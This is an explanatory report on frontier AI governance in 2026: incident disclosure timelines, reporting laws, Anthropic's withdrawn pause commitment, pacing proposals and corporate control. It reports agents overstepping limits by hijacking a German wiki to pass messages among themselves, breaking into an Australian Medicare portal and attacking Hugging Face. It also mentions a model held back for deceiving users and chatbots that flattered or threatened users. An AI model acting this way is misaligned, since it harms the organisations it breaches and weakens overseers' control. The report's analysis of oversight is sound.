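Other agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for programmers in the spring. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes two months of activity in which the agents passed messages to one another through roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after Reuters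 reported it. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that incident.

An internal OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal while researching medical spending for someone at the company, not during a hacking test. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament.

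OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

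| Incident | Event | OpenAI notices | Disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | 26 May | Late May | 26 August | Days | About 3 months |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | 5 September | Unclear | Weeks |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency, 23 September to the public | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days to the agency, 42 to the public |

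OpenAI was quickest to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already announced. That was also the most serious of the four incidents, which may partly explain the speed. OpenAI took weeks or months to disclose what nobody outside the company had noticed, and did not disclose the warning signs from May until its report of 26 August. OpenAI said it delayed disclosing the Medicare incident because it wanted to give the government a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The company apologised on 29 September and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

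### Which reporting laws applied

California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and Mission Local writes that the law didn't cover the wiki either. The Medicare breach very probably wouldn't have met the threshold, since it injured nobody and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition and were not yet in force.

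In Europe, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" already applied. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, but the European Commission would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the standard. The Code of Practice that OpenAI signed sets more specific deadlines. According to The Next Web, they are five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. There is no obvious deadline for reporting an agent that misbehaves without causing measurable damage.

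Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack is harder to settle, because it never intended to release the model mainly responsible, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such models. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The American administration had just cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, so OpenAI would have had more trouble arguing that its duties for that model had not begun.

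Australia had no statute specifically for AI incidents, and its government now plans one for 2027. Its general data-breach scheme covers personal information and requires the organisation that holds the information to give notice of a breach, so it seems not to have required anything of OpenAI here.

If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, nearly four weeks before it did. But the deadline would not have affected the 54 days before that, because it runs from when a developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company's own monitoring therefore largely determines when its legal duty to report begins, and a company that watches its agents less closely will have fewer incidents to report.

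Nobody knows how many incidents companies have missed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, of its models getting into real organisations' systems. Anthropic might never have found those cases if Hugging Face had not noticed another company's agents.

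Even a mandatory report may contain very little. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials would not learn from this whether similar incidents had happened before or how long the developer took to notice. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also limited in scope. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

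### Models that stay inside the company

Internal use means a developer runs a model for its own purposes before releasing it, or without ever doing so. Staff test the model, give it research and office work, and increasingly use it to write code and run experiments for later models. The developer is often the first user of its most capable model. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow if companies hold back dangerous models and use them to speed up their own research.

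The most important decision about ChatGPT was whether to release it, but the Hugging Face attack came before any release decision. SB 53 does cover internal use, requiring a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company also sends the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. Arnold and Llerena see a perverse incentive in duties of this kind, because unless the law sets a minimum, a company can reduce what it has to report by doing fewer or weaker assessments. They also criticise restrictions in some state laws on sharing the results with other authorities, which could keep a warning from a federal official able to act on it.

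The AI Act's recitals exempt a company's own model from the Act's duties when the company uses it only for internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product for others, but they also say that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This supports the Commission's view that its rules cover a frontier model before release, though the Act's definition of a model can still be used to argue the opposite. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories to the Code of Practice have promised to track and report incidents across a model's whole life.

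At federal level, the October directive to report rogue behaviour, which followed a model's stray visa applications, covers internal models but carries no penalty.

All these measures mainly cover risk management and information. They don't specify which staff may run an unreleased model, whether it may have internet access or who must agree before a suspended test restarts. OpenAI rewrote its rules on those subjects after the attack. After a severe alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company then widened its coverage.

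Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company should publicly name the person who can stop a training run or an agent, and show that someone has used or tested that power. They note that naming this person is a weak safeguard if rivals carry on. Even so, it would have been useful in early July 2026, when one part of OpenAI had seen the warning signs and another was deciding whether to resume.

### Why a settled practice is costly to reverse

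More than a billion people now use AI. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users who were attached to GPT-4o complained so loudly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, and did not permanently retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI met this resistance even though it had a better model to offer. A regulator that wanted to remove a popular service without a replacement would face much stronger resistance.

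Businesses have practical reasons to resist a rule that would remove a type of service they rely on. A company that has built its customer service on one developer's model has tested its instructions on that model, trained staff and perhaps let other contracts lapse. It could switch suppliers, with some inconvenience, if that developer withdrew the service, but it would have no alternative if a rule removed that type of service from every supplier at once.

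The developers have long commitments of their own. According to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them stretching years ahead. The length of the contracts is not public in full, but for illustration suppose the whole sum fell due evenly over ten years:

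$517 billion ÷ 10 years ≈ $52 billion a year, or about $142 million a day

Under that assumption, a two-month halt to everything Anthropic does would leave it owing about $8.6 billion for computing power it wasn't using. A halt to training alone would cost less, since the company could use the chips to serve existing models or perhaps sublet them. The estimate is also a maximum, and some agreements may allow the company to cancel or delay.

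The contracts push a company to keep earning a great deal of money, which makes a general stop very hard, but they don't oblige it to release any particular model or to give its test agents internet access. Rosenbacke and colleagues' conclusion that investors' money "will not let the companies slow down" is therefore too strong. Still, a mission-bound company with such contracts has to find the money like any other, and its managers are likely to feel the pressure whenever caution delays revenue.

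### What companies have reversed

Companies do reverse individual changes, sometimes quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April, after finding that the new version flattered users excessively. In February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five turns after the chatbot insulted and threatened users. It began relaxing the limit four days later.

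Official pressure has worked too. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used a law that predated ChatGPT to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, with more information about how it used personal data, a way to object to that use and a check on users' ages. But the settlement did not affect how OpenAI decided to launch its next product.

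OpenAI's reversals in 2026 were more expensive. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and it acknowledged significant costs and delays. It also cut off live internet access in the research environments involved and gave agents stored copies of web pages instead. Smalley and Greig report that in late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about the model's tendency to deceive users.

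Internal practices like these should be easier to reverse than public ones. No hospital or school depends on an OpenAI test agent having live internet access, and a developer that removed it would mainly lose time against rivals. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage. But outsiders rarely see internal practices, so there is little pressure to change them until something goes wrong, and the company's own managers have to object.

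Developers have also returned to staged release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its hacking-capable model Mythos to selected partners first, and in June OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. When OpenAI delayed GPT-2 in 2019, it did so on its own initiative, and outsiders matched the model within six months. The newer models were much more expensive to copy, and the government was watching, having just forced two Anthropic models offline in June. Apart from those two, both companies kept their existing chatbots and coding agents on sale throughout.

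## Anthropic's pause commitment, made in 2023 and dropped in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind them. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe if others carried on. No law required the promise or prevented its withdrawal. Nine months later the company delayed training its next model for safety reasons, though again no law required it to.

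### The 2023 policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The policy dealt with catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it could do either of two things, even if it needed further training that cost up to 1% as much as the original:

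- substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks
- show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks.

Those thresholds triggered safeguards in a fixed order. While training a model, Anthropic would test it for signs of the next level at least every three months. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to write the tests for level 4 and protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before Anthropic released the model, experts had to test it and find no risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic could build a model but couldn't meet the requirements for its level, it had to pause.

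The commitment went further than the AI Act or any of the state laws, none of which sets a point at which a company must stop training. It also applied regardless of what other companies did. A footnote ruled out relaxing the safeguards just because a competitor's model was already dangerous.

The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, but did not need the trust's consent. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its commitments substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly.

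### Amendments before 2026

Anthropic qualified the commitment well before dropping it. In October 2024 it added a footnote allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to regulate.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still summarized the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month the policy had its first serious test. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological weapon, so the policy led it to release the model with level 3 protections, including filters that block such requests. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed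 the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by staff who already had access to systems that process the weights. The change may be defensible, since protecting against one's own engineers is very hard, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

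The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that could automate research, meaning a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using it or stealing its weights. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically and report what it finds. A company could do all of this and continue training despite failing to make the strong argument.

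| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Explain publicly why the benefits justify the risks |
| Rivals' behaviour | No excuse for weaker safeguards | Determines whether Anthropic commits to the strictest measures |
| Future safety work | Requirements to meet before training or release | A public roadmap of goals that Anthropic can change |
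| Reporting | Descriptions of each significant new model | Risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review |

The new policy was better in some respects. Its risk reports cover internal models that pose significant extra risks, including any that do large-scale autonomous research, and most laws deal poorly with such models. In April, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

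Anthropic's main reason for the change was that overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful company paused, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic kept some commitments that apply when it can be confident that its competitors are taking similar measures. Time reported that Anthropic would also delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

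In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the drafting gave a further reason: some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause on its own.

According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's promises were worth anything. The second conclusion goes too far, given what happened with Claude Opus 4, but there is a good case for the first. People bind themselves in advance because they expect to be tempted later, and in 2023 competition was the obvious temptation. By Anthropic's own account, when it changed the policy it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead.

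California's SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but the law lets developers change their frameworks if they explain why. Anthropic also notes in the new policy that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The promise best known to outsiders was therefore probably not the one California could enforce.

### The competitive problem

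A simple game shows why a company might want to slow down but refuse to do so alone. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to pace their work or race. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both paced. If A alone then switches to pacing, A drops to 0 and B rises to 4.

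A fine can fix this. If the government took 2 points from any company that raced, a racing company would get 2 points instead of 4 against a slower rival and −1 instead of 1 against another racer, so both companies would pace. Any fine above 1 would be enough. A fine of 0.01 would be too small to change either company's choice, and a $1 million maximum has roughly the same problem.

But perhaps the table has the wrong numbers. A company that takes catastrophe seriously might score racing ahead of a slower rival as a 2, since it could still lose control of its own model. It would then prefer to pace if its rival paced (3 against 2) and race only if its rival raced (1 against 0). Two such companies could both pace without a fine if each had a reliable way to check what the other was doing.

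The right policy depends heavily on which table is closer to reality, and public statements in September 2026 pointed towards the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but not yet the details. But public agreement does not bind a company to slow down, and with more than two companies, a single one whose preferences match the first table can restart the race. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

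### Rivals' escape clauses

Anthropic's competitors had written the same worry into their own policies by early 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the change to its requirements, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

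Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, has a looser clause. The company describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The framework sets out no steps the company must take before departing from them.

The wording of Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had a similar effect. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes the framework listed, but a model would not meet that condition if a competitor's model already enabled the same catastrophe. This is a sensible way to measure how much harm one more model adds, but if every company measures risk this way, the first careless release lowers the standard for all the others.

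OpenAI's version is the best of the three because the company has to announce what it is doing. None of them lets an outsider decide whether a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards.

### When companies have held back

Companies have sometimes restrained themselves voluntarily, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it limited Mythos to selected partners. The company's February policy lists four capability thresholds: two for biological and chemical weapons, one for sabotage by AI and one for automated research. None is specifically about hacking, so the restriction seems to have come from the managers' judgment rather than a written threshold.

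The restriction has lasted in a modified form. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic described two versions of one model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This restraint also suits Anthropic's business, because it can still sell a very capable model to almost everyone.

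The delay announced on 30 November is probably a greater sacrifice. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance capabilities to alignment and related work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called a six-week delay substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

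Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion, so this was also an early test of whether public investors would punish caution. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Something else may have moved them, but the rise doesn't support the idea that a six-week delay is too damaging for a listed company.

The same announcement also shows the limits of restraint. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using an advanced new model to help build its successors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competition and investors. He said the company might lengthen the wait later. At METR's recent doubling time, AI time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days and by 46% to 77% in 60 to 90 days.

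### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic also announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

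This partly solves the checking problem in the second version of the game. A rival that doubts Anthropic's claims about its pace can read METR's findings, including that development had roughly doubled in speed in a year. Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted that finding publicised just before it listed its shares.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors, including METR. Amodei calls this kind of copying a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often then take an interest in the practice. OpenAI signed its contracts two months after the other company's commitment, much faster than any legislature acted.

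A bank examiner, however, works for a government that can fine or close the bank. METR's staff can look, warn and publish, but they have no authority to stop a training run, and Anthropic gave them access voluntarily.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published four options for doing it within the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, give example figures for each:

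1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, for instance by devoting all their computing power to customers.
2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** At least 70% goes to outside customers and 25% to safety research, whose code and results the company must publish.
3. **A delay on automated research.** Companies may use a model for AI research only nine months after it finishes training.
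4. **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The publication rule in the second option is clever because an auditor would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, but a company that has to publish the results has little reason to disguise one as the other. Lifland and colleagues consider the risk cap ideal, but warn that its subjective estimates make it vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. They think the government could impose a basic pause with almost no preparation.

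Amodei's proposal followed on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had been accelerating its own development since roughly that summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. In 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, he had thought a slowdown made little sense, but he now believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

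His plan has three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step without anyone else's consent, and that step doesn't slow AI progress by itself.

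In November Dario Amodei added principles for legislation. One would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, which is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023 and dropped in February. The company evidently still supports the rule if it applies to everybody. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he also says states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and opposes using compliance with a statute as a shield against liability.

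Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should police itself, particularly when the leading company suggests it. A slowdown would tend to keep the companies in their current order. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the more practical objection that nobody knows what pacing would involve. Pacing is easy to support in general but much harder to defend in any particular form. He expects governments to try it anyway and worries that they will pick a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

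### A model of six pacing rules

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to make the choice more precise by modeling one laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. The model begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task. Without regulation, this period lasts 18 months, and the laboratory spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

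Gan compares six rules. Four come directly from the AI Futures Project: a pause that gives all computing power to customers, minimum shares for customers and safety, a delay on the models used for research, and a ceiling on monthly risk. The fifth is a pause that moves research capacity into safety work. The sixth gives safety work extra computing power by taking it from customers, and leaves capability research unchanged.

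The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. Its hazard is the chance of it happening in a given month, if it has not happened already. Adding up the hazard over time gives a total, H, and

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard (H) of 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. At full speed, H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%. Part of the hazard builds up with every month a model is in use, and part comes from each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down therefore adds months of exposure and is worthwhile only if safety researchers use the time well.

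A regulator makes two promises: monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling of roughly 1%, and no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. Whether it can keep both depends on how productive safety research is. The final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling without protection. Bringing it down takes about 5.8 halvings, and at Gan's central estimate each takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, or 17.2 months altogether before rounding. The laboratory has at most 30 months, the normal 18 plus the 12 allowed:

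17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57

If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, no rule could keep both promises.

The best strategy Gan finds is to do safety research first and start the normal development path later. This works because computing power keeps growing during the delay. After a year the laboratory has four times as much, so it can repeat the original research programme with an eighth of its capacity instead of half and put the rest into safety. The safety research productivity this strategy requires is at most 21% above the minimum required under any rule. At that level of productivity, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

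In that version, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. No company with investors and contracts would voluntarily go two years without customers. If safety research is as productive as the central estimate, the version with the smallest loss to customers requires only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years.

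The results depend heavily on that productivity, which nobody has measured. They also get worse if early safety research is less useful or its lessons don't carry over to stronger models. The 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and many researchers would choose a much lower one. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) tests a milder policy that takes computing power only from customers and spends more of it on safety early. That policy cuts a starting probability of 75% to 51%, or one of 25% to 14%.

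The choice of rule also depends on whether a government would rather accept uncertainty about the delay or about the risk. If safety research disappoints, a ceiling holds the risk steady but lengthens the delay, while fixed shares of computing power keep the dates but increase the risk. The model includes the rival only as a deadline, so it can't show whether competing companies would accept any of these rules.

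### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

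American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Similar public statements don't normally prove an agreement, so this suit may well fail. But an actual agreement to slow development would be risky, even with good motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety, holding that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

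Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

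A company can still slow down alone without breaking antitrust law. It can also lobby alongside its rivals for a statute that slows them all, because the courts protect joint appeals to government. But it can't safely make a private agreement with them on pace, even though that would be much quicker than a statute. The SAFE AI draft would avoid the problem by letting a federal agency set the limit.

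### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. Others who signed want AI development to go faster. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the withdrawn pause commitment, and had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

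Some of the company's researchers had expressed similar worries. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, resigned in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed and leads the team that stress-tests alignment, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

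In his essay of 30 November, Amodei defends Anthropic against the same charge. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. He argues that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

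Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing toward both superintelligence and better safety practices, and drawing other companies into both races. He believes even the best practices are still woefully inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is, which no safety policy can settle.

Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Under the 2023 policy, the company could not have trained a sufficiently dangerous model until it met requirements it had written down in advance. In January, its leaders will decide for themselves how much progress is enough.

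## Whether corporate form matters less once regulation binds

A strict enough law would make the ownership of AI companies much less important for safety, because a company whose founder holds most of the votes would have to meet the same standard as one whose board has a public mission. As of early December 2026, no law did this for frontier models. Existing rules leave most decisions about training and release to the company, so it still matters who can overrule the chief executive. No one at Meta, Google, Anthropic or OpenAI is publicly known to have used that power to stop a release.

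### Why ownership might stop mattering

Every airline has to follow the same maintenance rules, whoever owns it, and a regulator can ground its planes. If frontier AI had rules like that, a greedy owner would comply to avoid the penalty, and a public-spirited one would have taken the required precautions anyway. Competition also discourages companies from going far beyond the legal minimum, because they would pay for precautions their rivals skip. Companies of every form should therefore end up close to the minimum.

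A hypothetical example shows how strict the law has to be for corporate form to matter less. Suppose that, without regulation, a commercially minded company would test a new model for two weeks and a cautious one for eight. Each company tests for its preferred time or the legal minimum, whichever is longer.

| Legal minimum | Commercial company tests for | Cautious company tests for | Difference |
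|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | None |

A moderate rule halves the difference that corporate form makes, so form will plausibly matter less once regulation binds. It will stop mattering only if the law requires at least as much as the most careful company would do voluntarily.

California's SB 53 doesn't fit any row of the table because it makes each large developer keep its own written promises. It would hold the commercial company to two weeks and the cautious one to eight, so the six-week difference would remain even though the law binds both.

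For the premise to hold in full, five things have to be true:

- The rules cover the decisions that could lead to a catastrophe.
- They apply before companies make those decisions.
- Authorities enforce them.
- Companies comply equally well whoever controls them.
- The companies don't write the rules themselves.

### Coverage and timing

The EU's ban on nudification apps comes closest to meeting the first two conditions. It applies before a system reaches the market and carries large fines, so the provider's obligations should depend little on who controls it.

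American and European rules on catastrophic risk are much looser. They require no permission to train a model and set no limit on the remaining risk, so the legal minimum for these decisions is close to the "none" row.

Timing is also a problem for corporate form, because companies are choosing their permanent structures before strict rules arrive. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. A later statute could set how either company tests its models, but it would be unusual for one to change who elects the directors.

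### Who can overrule management

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who could overrule the chief executive on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes | The board, whose members he can replace |
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half the votes | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
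| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders normally decide the other three | The board |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation elects all of them | The board, or the foundation's safety committee |

Zuckerberg's control of **Meta** comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. According to the company's 2025 proxy statement, he had about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, and his votes have defeated the proposal each time. He is also chairman and chief executive. The board could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the directors. His power to replace directors also limits the independent directors to whom he gave a say over releases in August 2026. Meta has kept some models closed, but its own management made those decisions.

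Page and Brin together control **Google** through their votes in its parent company, Alphabet, though neither has a majority alone. They gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but remain directors. In principle they could restrain Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, but Brin has pushed for speed. In a February 2025 memo reported by the New York Times, he urged staff working on Google's Gemini models to come to the office every weekday and recommended a 60-hour week. Google's managers made the earlier decision to hold back its chatbot LaMDA before 2023.

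### Anthropic's trust and its founders

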